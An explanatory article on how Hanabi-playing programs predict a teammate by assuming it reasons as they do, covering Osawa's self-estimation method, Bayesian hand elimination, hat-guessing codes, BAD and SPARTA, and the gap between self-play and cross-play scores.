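# Predicting a human teammate in cooperative games by assuming the teammate reasons as the agent does

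## Hanabi and the problem of predicting a teammate

Teammate simulation is a way of predicting what a partner in a cooperative game will do. A player reconstructs what the partner can see and applies a decision rule to that view to get the partner's likely action. If the partner's action depends on something only the partner can see, a player who predicts the partner well can also use the action to infer what the partner saw. People make this kind of inference constantly. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who comes up behind stopped cars, asks why the other drivers stopped, and infers that there is a pedestrian out of sight.

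To do the same, a computer program needs a decision rule to stand in for the partner's, and the most readily available one is its own. Hirotaka Osawa, a researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, built programs of this kind from 2015 on for the card game Hanabi. The game suits the problem because players cannot see their own cards and have very few ways to tell each other about them.

### The rules

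Antoine Bauza's card game Hanabi won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize, in 2013. Players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 up to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 in every colour. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's hand but not their own.

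The team shares eight hint tokens and can survive two mistakes; the third ends the game. On each turn a player must do exactly one of these things:

- Play a card. If it is the next number in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and counts as a mistake. A player may try this with a card they know nothing about.
- Discard a card, face up, and get one hint token back. This is illegal while the team still has all eight.
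- Give a hint. The player spends a token, names one colour or one number, and points to every card in the partner's hand that matches.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a replacement. A hint must identify every card it applies to. The rules from Cocktail Games, the French publisher, forbid pointing at only one of two green cards, or even stressing one of them. They also forbid passing, so on every turn a player must give a hint, play a card or discard one. Finishing a stack earns back a token. If the deck runs out, each player gets one last turn, and the team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25.

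Sources differ on what the team scores after a third mistake, which matters for reading the research. The German rulebook, Abacusspiele's *Hanabi Regel*, gives zero points, however many cards the team had played. Bard and colleagues follow that rule, as does a 2025 benchmark, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. In much of the earlier research, the team kept its points. Osawa (2015), in *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*, used this scoring and also dropped the bonus token for a finished stack. Osawa and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation*, also let the team keep its points, for simplicity, but noted that the official score is zero.

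The choice can change which team looks better. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, scored three collections of two-player games both ways:

| Team | Mean score, zero after three mistakes | Mean score, points kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two rule-based programs | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| A person and a program | 7.2 | 12.1 |

Under the official rule, which takes away all of a team's points after a third mistake, the mixed teams scored 3.5 points lower than the pairs of programs. If teams keep their points, the deficit disappears. A third mistake ended 57.4% of the mixed games and 26.0% of the program-only games, so the official rule lowered the mixed teams' scores far more. This is roughly what Bard and colleagues had expected. They thought the scoring rule would make little difference when an agent plays with its own copy, since a copy does not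 misread it, but a good deal of difference when the partners are strangers.

### What a hint leaves out

The literal information in a hint is what it conveys under the rules alone, regardless of who gave it or why. A player told "These two are green" learns that those two cards are green and the other three are not.

Hints are scarce in Hanabi. A perfect game needs 25 successful plays, and each of those cards has both a colour and a number. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards, and four from finished stacks (the fifth stack ends the game). One hint can cover several cards, but 29 are still too few to identify all 25 cards in full.

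Fukushima and colleagues illustrate the shortage with a single card, from its holder's point of view. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. Earlier hints have ruled out green, yellow, white and the number 1 for this card, so it is a red or blue 2, 3, 4 or 5. Between the partner's hand and the discard pile, the holder can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Subtracting all visible cards from the deck, including those on the stacks, leaves eight that this one could be: a red 2, a red 3, a red 4, the red 5, a blue 2, two blue 4s and the blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s would fit on the stacks, so playing the card would fail with probability 5/8.

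On the next turn of the example, the partner hints "blue" and points to only this card. Under the rules, this eliminates the red candidates. Four candidates remain, two of them blue 4s, so the chance of a successful play rises to only one half.

But the partner can see the card and chose to spend a token on it. A blue 2 would already be useless, and the blue 5 could not be played yet. Suppose, for illustration, that the partner points out a card by its colour nine times in ten when it is playable and one time in ten when it is not. The second figure is above zero because players sometimes point out a 5 to save it from being discarded. The two blue 4s then have a combined weight of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the other two candidates have 0.1 each. The chance that the card is playable is now 1.8 out of 2.0, or 90%.

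When a partner discards instead of hinting, the holder can learn from the missing hint, even though under the rules a discard conveys nothing about the holder's hand. The partner in this example fails to hint at a playable card only one time in ten. If that partner had discarded one turn earlier, with hint tokens to spare, the combined weight of the three playable candidates would have fallen to 0.3 and that of the five others to 4.5. The chance that the card was playable would then have dropped from 37.5% to about 6%. This ignores the holder's other four cards, any of which might have given the partner something to hint about.

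Both calculations have the same form:

P(my card is *v*, given that my partner did *a*) ∝ *n*(*v*) × P(my partner does *a*, given that my card is *v*)

Here *n*(*v*) is the number of copies of *v* that the holder cannot see and that the hints still allow. Two careful players would agree on this count. The other factor is a claim about how the partner acts. If the partner were equally likely to act this way whichever candidate the card was, that factor would cancel and leave only the count.

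Fukushima and colleagues prove a careful version of that last point and use it to test whether players learn more from each other than literal counting tells them. They split each of the partner's actions into a free choice (which colour or number to name) and a response that the rules fix (which cards the hint touches). They show that, over many games, cards fail exactly as often as literal counting predicts if the shuffle is fair, the acting player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through that response.

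Cards played by human pairs fail far less often than literal counting predicts. In 425 games from the public site hanab.live, literal counting predicted that 31.4% of the cards people played would fail, but 5.3% did. For cards that exactly one hint had pointed to, the predicted failure rate was 41.1% and the actual rate was 5.5%. Cards that no hint had pointed to, which made up only 5% of plays, failed 22.3% of the time against a predicted 68.5%. People were not simply picking the card with the lowest literal risk, which would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns.

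These are probably not casual players, since the site's community publishes a system of agreed meanings. We also can't tell from the game logs whether players used chat or other side channels, so I would not rely on the exact size of the gap. Still, a difference of 26 percentage points is hard to explain by chat alone, and the habit behind it doesn't seem to require training. Bard and colleagues observe that in their first game, complete beginners signal playable cards and confidently play cards they can only partly identify.

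### Policies and conventions

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation a player can face. The nine-in-ten habit above is a small part of a policy. A convention is a shared meaning that an action has beyond what it conveys under the rules.

Some Hanabi conventions have a rationale that a stranger could work out during play. If my partner gives a hint about one card, that card is probably playable, because my partner would otherwise have little reason to use a hint token. Other conventions are arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left. This works when both players know the convention, but a newcomer has no way to guess it.

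Programs easily pick up arbitrary conventions in self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. The copy always follows the same conventions. Bard and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm many times from different random starts. One of the resulting agents used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. The agents selected for two-player tests each averaged about 20 points or more with their own copies, but scores fell sharply when Bard and colleagues paired them with one another. Some agents scored close to zero with every partner except their own copies.

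The second kind of test, cross-play, pairs an agent with teammates it did not train with. Researchers often pair agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm, as *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) does. In its three-player results, the average score of agents trained with Other-Play, a method designed to discourage arbitrary conventions, still fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) treats a large drop like this as a sign that agents rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions from their training.

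*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which introduced that method, describes cross-play as an easy proxy for whether a training method has potential with human partners. It is easy because it requires no human players. But a person may differ from the agent in ways that another training run of the same algorithm would not.

### Seeing what the partner sees, and doing what the partner would do

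To fill in the factor in the earlier formula that describes the partner, an agent has to do two different jobs, which Osawa and colleagues call simulating the other player's observation and simulating the other player's behaviour.

Observation simulation reconstructs what the teammate could see and know. In two-player Hanabi this is mostly routine. The agent supposes that it holds a particular hand. The partner would then see those five cards, the stacks, the discard pile, the remaining tokens and the record of past hints. The agent must also leave out the partner's own cards, which the agent can see but the partner cannot. It then repeats the process for a different hand.

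The rules don't fully determine what a human partner knows. People forget hints, whereas the game software that Bard and colleagues released gives programs a full record of them by default. People also pick up cues that aren't in the rules, such as a partner's eye movements or hesitation. Abacusspiele concedes that staying silent is nearly impossible and lets each group decide how much talk to allow. Even so, an agent that knows the rules knows most of the information its partner has.

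Behaviour simulation works out what the teammate would do given that view. The rules barely help here, because they only limit the partner to at most five plays, five discards and ten hints. The choice among these depends on the partner's policy, and sensible players with the same view can choose differently. Osawa and colleagues describe a player A who enjoys risk and a player B who does not. A gives B a hint that shows a card is probably playable, and expects B to play it, but B waits to learn more. If A treats the wait as evidence about A's own cards, assuming that B shares A's appetite for risk, A will mistake B's caution for information about those cards.

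The agent still has to assume some policy for its partner. Osawa's 2015 program used its own policy, on the stated premise that the partner thinks as oneself does. This same-algorithm assumption is true when the partner is a copy of the program. In the 2021 experiments the partner was a person, and Osawa and colleagues acknowledged that this could introduce modelling error, a difference between what the agent's model predicts the teammate will do and what the teammate does. The agent would still reconstruct the partner's view more or less correctly, but it would infer its own hidden cards from what it would have done in the partner's position. Those inferences could be wrong if the person was following a different rule.

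## Inferring one's own cards by simulating the teammate

Osawa's self-estimation method starts with a program that never guesses about its own cards and adds one step, in which the program infers them from the partner's last move.

Osawa presented the method in *Solving Hanabi* at a workshop on computer poker and imperfect information in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. In a Japanese conference paper the same year, Osawa set out the procedure step by step and traced the idea to the "blind self", a psychologists' term for what other people can see about a person but the person cannot. A Hanabi player's hand fits this description because only the other players can see it.

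### The rules the program plays by

In Osawa's terms, a card is playable if its holder is certain that it would fit on a stack, and discardable if its holder is certain that it never will. The holder doesn't need to know exactly which card it is. Before anyone has played, any card known to be a 1 is playable, whatever its colour. Once the yellow stack is complete, any card known to be yellow is discardable.

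The deterministic strategy takes the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the player holds a playable card, play it.
2. If the player holds a discardable card, discard it.
3. If the partner holds a card that would fit on a stack, hint its colour or its number.
4. If the partner holds no such card, choose at random one of the partner's cards that the partner knows nothing about, and hint its colour or its number.
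5. If the partner holds no such card and there are no hint tokens left, discard a card at random.

The list doesn't cover a player who has run out of tokens while the partner holds a playable card. Presumably the program discards at random then too. Rules 3 to 5 leave some choices to chance, so "deterministic" here means that the program acts on what it knows for certain. Osawa and colleagues later called this strategy the outer-state strategy and the version with self-estimation the self-recognition strategy.

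By 2021 Osawa and colleagues had made several changes to the program's rules. The program now also hinted at useless cards, so that the partner could discard them safely, and it generally preferred number hints to colour hints. It also recognised more cards as useless. For example, if both green 4s are in the discard pile, the green 5 can never be played. For the experiment on self-estimation, they split rule 1 in two after watching people play. The program first played cards that were safe on their number alone, and it preferred giving hints to making plays that also relied on colour. They found that this split made little difference, and went back to the simpler rule in later experiments.

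Rule 1 makes the program safe but wasteful of hint tokens. Suppose no one has played a card yet, and the partner hints "green" to point out a green 1. The card could still be any green card from 1 to 5, so the program doesn't play it until a second hint gives the number. The partner has to use two tokens to get one card played, and self-estimation can save the second.

### Eliminating hands

Self-estimation comes in at rule 4. When the program gets that far down the list, it has no certain play or discard, and its partner holds nothing that would fit on a stack. The deterministic version would now spend a token on a random hint. The self-estimating version looks back at the partner's last move instead:

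1. It lists every hand it could be holding, given the hints it has received and the cards it can see.
2. It rebuilds the game as it stood before the partner's last move, including the stacks, the deck and the discard pile.
3. It places each possible hand in that rebuilt game, which gives the view the partner would have had. This is the observation simulation.
4. It applies the rule list to that view and gets the action the partner would have taken. This is the behaviour simulation. Osawa writes the rule list as a function *F*, which takes a view of the game and returns an action.
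5. It deletes every hand for which the simulated action differs from the real one.
6. For each card it holds, it counts the identities that card has in the remaining hands. If the most common identity appears more than 2.5 times as often as the next, the program treats the card as identified.

The program then applies its ordinary rules to the identified card. If the green stack is empty and the program concludes that the card is green 1, rule 1 applies and the program plays it, just as it would if it had learned the card's identity from two hints.

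Step 4 uses the same-algorithm assumption. The 2021 version keeps this step, and Osawa and colleagues describe how they simulated the partner: "we used our own action decision algorithm".

Osawa chose the factor of 2.5 because it scored highest in preliminary simulations. The 2021 version accepts an identity at 1.8 times the runner-up, a factor Osawa and colleagues also found by trial. Both factors compare the two leading candidates and don't measure the probability that the leader is correct.

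Osawa's group also tried varying the strictness of this test during play. In *協力ゲーム Hanabi における相手の思考時間を戦略の指標に加えたエージェントの開発と評価* (roughly, the development and evaluation of a Hanabi agent that takes the partner's thinking time into account), Saito, Kato and Osawa adjusted how reliable an estimate had to be according to how long the partner had thought. They found no significant change in the score or in how often the estimates were right.

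The number of possible hands is a practical obstacle. At the start of a two-player game, a player sees only the partner's five cards, so any of the other 45 could be in the player's own hand. That allows 1,221,759 different sets of five, ignoring order, and the program has to simulate the partner's decision for each one. Osawa also ran a version with two-card hands, which reduces the number to 1,128.

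To save computation, Osawa simulated only the partner's most recent move. The program therefore can't use patterns across turns, such as a partner passing over the same card three turns in a row. In principle, it could rule out more possible hands by simulating the earlier moves too.

Stopping after one move also avoids a regress. A partner who uses self-estimation draws conclusions from the program's earlier moves. To simulate that partner exactly, the program would have to simulate the partner simulating the program, and so on back to the first turn. If the simulated partner follows only the five basic rules, the simulation is inexact even when the real partner is a copy of the program, because the copy will sometimes play a card based on an estimate when the simulated partner would not.

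### The same procedure as Bayes' rule

The elimination procedure is a special case of the formula in the previous section. For a possible hand *h* and the partner's observed action *a*:

P(*h*, given *a*) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*a*, given *h*)

where P(*a*, given *h*) is 1 if *F* returns *a* when the program holds *h*, and 0 if it returns anything else.

The probability that a particular card is the green 1, for example, is the total weight of the surviving hands in which it is the green 1, divided by the total weight of all surviving hands. The formula must weigh whole hands because the partner chooses an action after looking at all five cards.

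P(*h*) replaces the earlier count *n*(*v*). If the shuffle is fair, P(*h*) is proportional to the number of ways of drawing the hand. There are three green 1s and one green 5, so a hand with a green 1 should count three times as much as the same hand with a green 5 instead. Osawa writes hands as lists of card names, such as {R1, R1, G2, G2, W1}, and does not specify whether each list counts once or, as a fair shuffle requires, once for every way of drawing it.

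The other factor can only be 1 or 0, so a single mismatch rules out a hand completely, with no allowance for exceptions like those in the earlier nine-in-ten example. If the partner departs from the rules even once, the program may rule out the hand it is actually holding, and counting the remaining hands can't restore it.

Even when the partner follows the rules perfectly, the same view can lead to different actions, because rules 3 to 5 involve random choices. Osawa's 2015 paper does not explain what then counts as a match. The program might keep every hand for which the partner's actual action was possible, or it might draw one random action for each hand and keep the hand only if that action matches the actual one. The first method ignores how likely each hand makes the action. With enough hands, the second approximates the true likelihoods, because a hand that makes the actual action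 more likely is kept more often.

### A hint on the first turn

In Osawa's example, no one has played a card yet, and the partner hints that the program's rightmost card is green. The partner is more likely to give this hint if the card is playable, so the program concludes that the card is the green 1 and plays it.

To keep the count simple, we ignore the five cards in the partner's hand. The rightmost card is one of ten green cards, and the other four come from the 40 cards that are not green, so there are 913,900 ways to draw such a hand.

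If the rightmost card is a green 1, it fits on a stack, so rule 3 allows the partner to hint about it whatever the other four cards are. All 274,170 of these hands remain possible. If the rightmost card is a green 2, 3, 4 or 5, the partner would hint about it only under rule 4, which requires that nothing in the hand fits on a stack. Every 1 fits on the first turn, so the agent can rule out any of these hands with a 1 among the other four cards, because the partner would have hinted about the 1 instead. Only about 22% of the hands with a green 2, 3, 4 or 5 on the right remain possible.

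The table shows the resulting probabilities. Those in the last column hold if the partner is equally likely to pick any card a rule allows, and then equally likely to choose colour or number.

| Rightmost card | Literal information only | Partner could have given this hint | Weighted by how likely the hint was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 1 | 30% | 65.7% | 84.0% |
| Green 2, 3 or 4 (each) | 20% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
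| Green 5 | 10% | 4.9% | 2.3% |

Both matching methods identify the card as the green 1. It appears 6.7 times as often as the runner-up with the looser method and about 18 times as often with the weighted one, both above the threshold of 2.5. But the estimated risk of a mistake is about one in three with the looser method and about one in six with the weighted one.

Taken literally, the hint gives the green 1 a probability of 30%. The program raises this figure by assuming that the partner puts rule 3 ahead of rule 4. If the partner described cards from right to left regardless of what they were, the probability would stay at 30%.

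### The green card and the discard

Osawa and colleagues give another example, in which the partner discards instead of hinting. The green and yellow stacks each stand at 1. The program knows that its two leftmost cards are green and knows nothing else about its hand. The partner has just discarded a card, and the program considers what its leftmost card could be:

- If it were a green 2, it would fit on the stack. The partner would have hinted its number instead of discarding, so the program deletes these hands.
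- If it were a green 1, it would be useless. Under the 2021 rules the partner would have pointed that out, also by number, so these hands go too.
- If it were a green 3, the partner would have had no particular reason to mention it and could have discarded. These hands stay, provided that nothing else in them called for a hint.

By the same reasoning, the green 4 and green 5 also remain possible, though the example does not mention them. If the program can't see any green 3s or 4s elsewhere, the green 3 and green 4 are equally common among the surviving hands, so neither passes the test. The discard has narrowed the possibilities, but the program still can't identify the card.

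Suppose instead that one of the two green 4s is already in the discard pile. If every way of drawing the hand counts separately, the leftmost card is now a green 3 twice as often as it is a green 4 or a green 5. That ratio meets the 2021 threshold of 1.8 but not the 2015 threshold of 2.5. If each list of card names counts only once, the ratio falls to 1.5, which meets neither threshold.

The example also depends on the order of the partner's rules. A discard is evidence against the green 1 and the green 2 only if the partner would have hinted about them *before* considering that discard. This can fail in three ways.

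First, the partner may have known that the discarded card was useless. Both the 2015 list and the priorities described in 2021 put discarding a useless card ahead of giving a hint. A partner following either would have made the same discard even if they saw a green 2, so the green 2 should remain a candidate.

Second, the team may have been out of hint tokens. In that case the partner could not have given even a useful hint, so the agent again learns nothing about the green cards from the discard.

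The third problem is more serious because it affects the discards that remain. In the 2015 list, the partner gives a random hint under rule 4 if it has a token but nothing useful to point out. It discards at random only under rule 5, when no tokens are left. This means that as long as the program holds cards it knows nothing about, the partner discards only when it knows the card is useless or when there are no tokens. Neither kind of discard shows that the program's cards weren't worth a hint, so the inference in the example would never be valid under those rules.

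It becomes valid if the partner sometimes discards at random while the team still has tokens. Osawa and colleagues' 2021 paper lists random hints and random discards together without ranking them in the text. The old order seems to have still held, because in a later experiment in the same paper the program paused longer before low-priority actions, waiting 7.5 seconds before a random hint and 9.5 seconds before a random discard.

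The program's inferences may still have been sound, with the problem only in the explanation. The program simulates the partner by running the rules, so it should keep the green 2 as a possibility whenever the rules would have produced the discard anyway. But the case shows how sensitive the method is to details of the partner's policy. Two partners could use the same five rules and differ only in the order of rules 4 and 5. The same discard would then rule out two cards if one partner made it and none if the other did.

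### Scores in simulated games

Osawa tested the method in 100 simulated games per strategy, with both players using the same strategy, and included two other strategies for comparison. In the full-information strategy, players could see both hands but not the deck. They played any playable card they held, gave a hint to pass the turn when only their partner had one, and otherwise discarded their least valuable card. The random strategy gave a hint 30% of the time, discarded a random card 40% of the time and played a random card 30% of the time.

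| Strategy | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 24.6 | 1.10 |
| Self-estimation | 15.85 | 2.26 |
| Deterministic | 14.53 | 2.24 |
| Random | 2.20 | 1.60 |

Osawa reports statistically significant differences between all pairs of strategies. Self-estimation added 1.32 points to the deterministic score. With 100 games each and these standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.7 to 1.9 points. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but Osawa chose the acceptance factor for its high score in earlier simulations, which may slightly inflate the result.

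The deterministic players scored about 10 points less than players who could see their own cards, and self-estimation recovered only 13% of that difference. The gain may be small partly because the program used self-estimation only when it had no better option, and then looked at only one move.

The Japanese paper mentions games with two-card and five-card hands but gives only one set of scores. These are probably for the normal five-card game, because Bouzy's talk on Hanabi programs, *Hanabi* (2017), lists Osawa's result of about 15 points as a five-card score.

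Osawa also describes a position from one of the games to show what self-estimation adds. The program's partner hinted "1" about a single card, and the program concluded that the card was the yellow 1 and played it. The deterministic strategy could not have reached a decision there. The position in the paper can't be right, though, because it has the yellow stack at 3. Playing a yellow 1 would be a mistake, and the only 1 that would fit is blue. The average scores are better evidence for the method than this example.

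How the program compared with people is less clear. Osawa collected 20 games by human players under the same conditions, and according to the abstract of the Japanese paper, the simulated scores were close to the human average. But the paper gives no figure for that average. The abstract of *Solving Hanabi* also mentions a comparison with human play without giving a number.

Two years later, *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* noted that no one had studied the average score in a typical game. Its guess, based on experience, was that people would score between 15 and 20 in a first game with an unfamiliar partner, and that players who knew the game well would routinely reach 20 or more. A score of 15.85 would be at the low end of the first range. The comparison is loose, since Osawa had changed the official rules on scoring and bonus tokens. The program also had an advantage over people meeting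 for the first time, because its partner chose its moves by the same rules.

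## Why the agents were assumed to run the same algorithm

Osawa tested the 2015 program only with copies of itself. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation*, the 2021 paper by Osawa and colleagues, explains that the earlier work assumed the same algorithm "so that no error arose in the modeling of the other party". That makes sense for a first test, because if the program had misjudged its cards while playing with a stranger, the scores would not have shown whether the fault was in its inference or in its model of the stranger. But sharing an algorithm does not entirely rule out modelling error.

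### The argument for using one's own policy

The case for the same-algorithm assumption has four steps:

1. To learn about its own cards from a teammate's action, an agent needs to know how likely that action was for each hand it might hold. It therefore needs a policy for the teammate.
2. The agent already has a complete policy, namely its own.
3. The agent can work out what the teammate would have seen for each possible hand.
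4. If the teammate uses the agent's policy and the agent rebuilds the teammate's view correctly, the agent never rules out the hand it is really holding.

An agent that uses only literal information still assumes a policy for its teammate, in effect one where the teammate's choices don't depend on the agent's hidden cards. In Hanabi, that is usually a worse model of the teammate than the agent's own policy.

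Using the agent's own policy to predict the teammate also requires no records of how the teammate plays. The 20 games that people played in Osawa's study were far too few to learn a policy from.

The last step has a short proof. Let *h\** be the real hand, and let *o*(*h*) be the view the teammate would have had if the agent held *h*. Suppose the policy *F* is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same action for the same view.

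- The teammate saw *o*(*h\**), because *h\** is the hand the agent was holding.
- The teammate runs *F*, so its action was *a* = *F*(*o*(*h\**)).
- The agent deletes a hand *h* only if *F*(*o*(*h*)) differs from *a*.
- For *h\** the two are equal, so the agent keeps *h\**.

Deleting other hands also makes the real hand, *h\**, more probable. If the surviving hands had a combined probability of *S* before the action, the probability of *h\** becomes P(*h\**)/*S*, which is at least P(*h\**) because *S* is never more than 1.

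The agent's best guess can still be wrong. If the surviving hands include two ways of holding a green 3 for every way of holding a green 4, an agent with the green 4 will guess green 3. The proof also requires *o*(*h\**) to contain everything that influenced the teammate, including any conclusions it drew from earlier moves.

### Copies that mislead each other

The proof doesn't cover Osawa's rules, because they include random choices. Suppose the partner gives a random hint on the first turn, when the program holds a green 2, a blue 3, a red 4, a white 5 and a yellow 2. If the partner picks one of the five cards with equal probability, then hints its colour or its number with equal probability, it hints "2" a fifth of the time and gives each of the eight other possible hints a tenth of the time.

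Suppose the program simulates its partner by making one random draw for each hand. For the real hand, the chance that the simulated hint matches the actual one is 0.2² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.12. The program would therefore rule out the hand it actually holds 88% of the time, even though its partner is an exact copy and it has rebuilt the partner's view perfectly.

This does less damage early in the game, when the program counts card identities across a huge number of hands and many other hands with a green 2 in the same position will survive. But when only a few hands are still possible, a single unlucky draw can remove the real one and leave only false ones, or none.

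The program could instead keep every hand for which the partner *might* have taken the action. This never rules out the real hand, but the program can still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the red stack stands at 1, and the only red cards the program can't see are one red 2 and two red 4s. The partner hints "red" about a single card in the program's hand, and has no useful hint to give about the other four. The card can be a red 4 in two ways and a red 2 in one, so the program would settle on red 4 under the 2021 threshold of 1.8.

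A partner who saw the red 2 would certainly have pointed it out, and would have done so by colour half the time. A partner who saw a red 4 would have hinted at random and said "red" a tenth of the time. The weights are 1 × 0.5 for the red 2 and 2 × 0.1 for the red 4, so the card is 71% likely to be a red 2. The partner was probably asking the program to play the card, but the program would hold on to it.

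Weighting each hand by how likely the partner would be to take the observed action with it fixes both problems. The real hand's probability never drops to zero, because the partner's action was possible with that hand. The probabilities are also right on average, as long as the program uses the correct frequencies for its partner's random choices.

Neither Osawa's 2015 paper nor the 2021 paper explains which method the program used. The 2021 paper describes the test only as a comparison between the simulated action and the actual one. The claim that identical algorithms removed modelling error is true of a deterministic program, or of one that weighs hands by probability, but it isn't clear that Osawa's program was either.

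Two programs can also avoid the problem by starting their random number generators from the same seed, so that each can reproduce the other's draws.

### Hat-guessing codes

Other Hanabi researchers relied on the same assumption, often more heavily than Osawa did. In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), Cox and colleagues noticed that Hanabi resembles mathematical puzzles in which people can see everyone's hat except their own. They adapted the solution to these puzzles into two Hanabi strategies, one of which reached a perfect score of 25 in 75% of simulated games.

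Bard and colleagues describe how HatBot, a program of this kind, gives each of its four teammates an instruction with a single hint. In the five-player game, each player holds four cards and can be told to play or discard any one of them, so there are eight possible instructions. We can number the plays 0 to 3 and the discards 4 to 7. A fixed rule determines the right instruction for any hand. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a player can name a colour or a number to any of four teammates.

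Suppose that Alice looks at the other hands and works out instruction 2 for Bob, 5 for Carol, 0 for Dan and 6 for Eve. These add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so Alice gives the hint that stands for 5. Bob can see Carol's, Dan's and Eve's hands, so he works out their instructions and adds them up to get 11. He must add 2 to get a remainder of 5, so his own instruction is 2 and he plays his third card. The others find their own instructions in the same way.

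This works only if everyone uses exactly the same rule. If Bob looks at Eve's hand and thinks the right instruction for her is 7 instead of 6, he will calculate 1 for himself and wrongly play his second card. A newcomer who took Alice's hint at face value would learn something true about one hand but miss the message.

The code works extremely well between programs that share it. Osawa and colleagues cite an average score of 24.7 for Cox's method with five players. In Bard and colleagues' tests, a later program with a similar code averaged 24.89 with five players but 19.45 with two, where a hint can instruct only one player.

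### One belief for the whole team

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) let a program learn its own conventions in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They also dealt with the regress that Osawa cut short, in which each player has to simulate the other simulating them.

In their method, all players track one *public belief*, which is a probability for each hidden card given only what everyone at the table has observed. Because every player runs the same calculation on the same public information, they all get the same answer, and nobody needs to guess what anyone else has concluded.

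On each turn, the method chooses a plan for the player who is about to move. The plan gives an action for every set of cards that the player might be able to see. The player looks up what they do see and takes the corresponding action. All the players know the plan, so they can update the public belief:

P(the player saw *x*, given that the player did *a*) ∝ P(the player saw *x*) × [1 if the plan gives *a* for *x*, otherwise 0]

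This is the same elimination step as Osawa's, but here the matching is exact because the plan fully determines the action. The method may choose the plan itself at random, which it needs to do to discover new conventions during training. The players share a random seed before the game, so they always draw the same plan.

Foerster and colleagues compare the shared seed to the habits of reasoning that people share in card games. This seems to overstate the similarity, since people who play together may well share a convention but can't reproduce each other's random choices.

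Foerster and colleagues justify the shared knowledge on the grounds that the agents train together, so each agent's policy is available to all of them. Their method left 40% less uncertainty about players' hands than literal information did. They report an average score of 24.174 in the two-player game, but Bard and colleagues' table gives 23.92 for the same method.

### Searching from an agreed policy

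In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020) used the partner's policy to predict its future moves as well as to interpret its past ones. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a *blueprint*, a deterministic policy that all the players know in advance. In the simplest version, one player searches for better moves while the others follow the blueprint.

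After each move by a partner, the searcher updates the probability of every hand it could be holding, based on whether the blueprint would have produced that move. On its turn, it draws possible hands from this distribution and simulates the rest of the game many times for each legal action, with everyone following the blueprint after that action. It then picks the action with the best average score.

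Lerer and colleagues prove that this can't do much harm:

*V*(search) − *V*(blueprint) ≥ −2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*

Here *V* is the expected score, *T* the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of the reward on one turn, |*A*| the number of actions, and *N* the number of simulated games per decision. With unlimited simulation, the searching team would do at least as well as the blueprint team.

The bound is very loose. For a game of 70 turns with 20 possible actions and at most one point at stake per turn, the loss it permits falls below one point only at about 7.8 million simulated games per decision. The searcher used about 150,000 in an entire game. Its scores are much better evidence of how well it plays. Search raised the average of SmartBot, a handwritten program, from 22.99 to 24.21 in two-player games.

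The proof assumes that the partner follows the blueprint, because the searcher uses the blueprint both to estimate which hands are likely and to predict how the partner will respond. If the partner follows some other policy, the searcher evaluates its moves using wrong estimates and wrong predictions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The assumption that a teammate reasons as the agent does can fail even when both run the same search software. Suppose Alice searches and finds a better move than the blueprint's. Bob also searches, but his model of Alice leaves out her search, so he interprets her move as if she had followed the blueprint and misjudges his own cards. Lerer and colleagues report that teams whose players search independently do poorly.

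Lerer and colleagues had each player reproduce the other's search, down to the random seed. One player, Alice, also has to work out what her teammate Bob would have done with hands she knows he doesn't have, because Bob has to consider those hands. At the start of a two-player game, this can mean repeating a search for nearly 10 million possible situations. The players therefore agree in advance on a limit to computation and use the blueprint when a search would exceed it. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about 90 hours of processor time on one core, compared with 2 hours when only one player searched.

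The best version averaged 24.61 out of 25 in two-player games and got a perfect score in 75.5% of them. Its blueprint came from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a learning method that averaged 24.08 without search.

Facebook AI (2019), in its announcement of these results, called it completely safe to assume a shared blueprint because no one in a cooperative game would want to deceive a teammate. But a sincere partner can still use a blue hint to mean something different. Lerer and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say that the method assumes perfect knowledge of the other players' policies. They consider this reasonable for robots in one factory or self-driving cars from one company, which may in fact all run the same algorithm.

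### What self-play scores reward

Most early Hanabi research measured success in self-play, where an agent's teammates are copies of itself. The same-algorithm assumption is true in that setting, so methods that exploit it more fully tend to score higher. From 2018 on, a Hanabi competition at a computer games conference also had a contest for mixed teams, but the record scores in the literature were for teams of copies.

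*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, shows that those scores are a poor guide to how well an agent plays with other partners. The team trained 12 agents with each of four variants of SAD, then paired agents trained with the same variant. The auxiliary task in the table trains the agent to predict whether each card is playable or can be discarded.

| Training method | Mean score in self-play | Mean score in cross-play |
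|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

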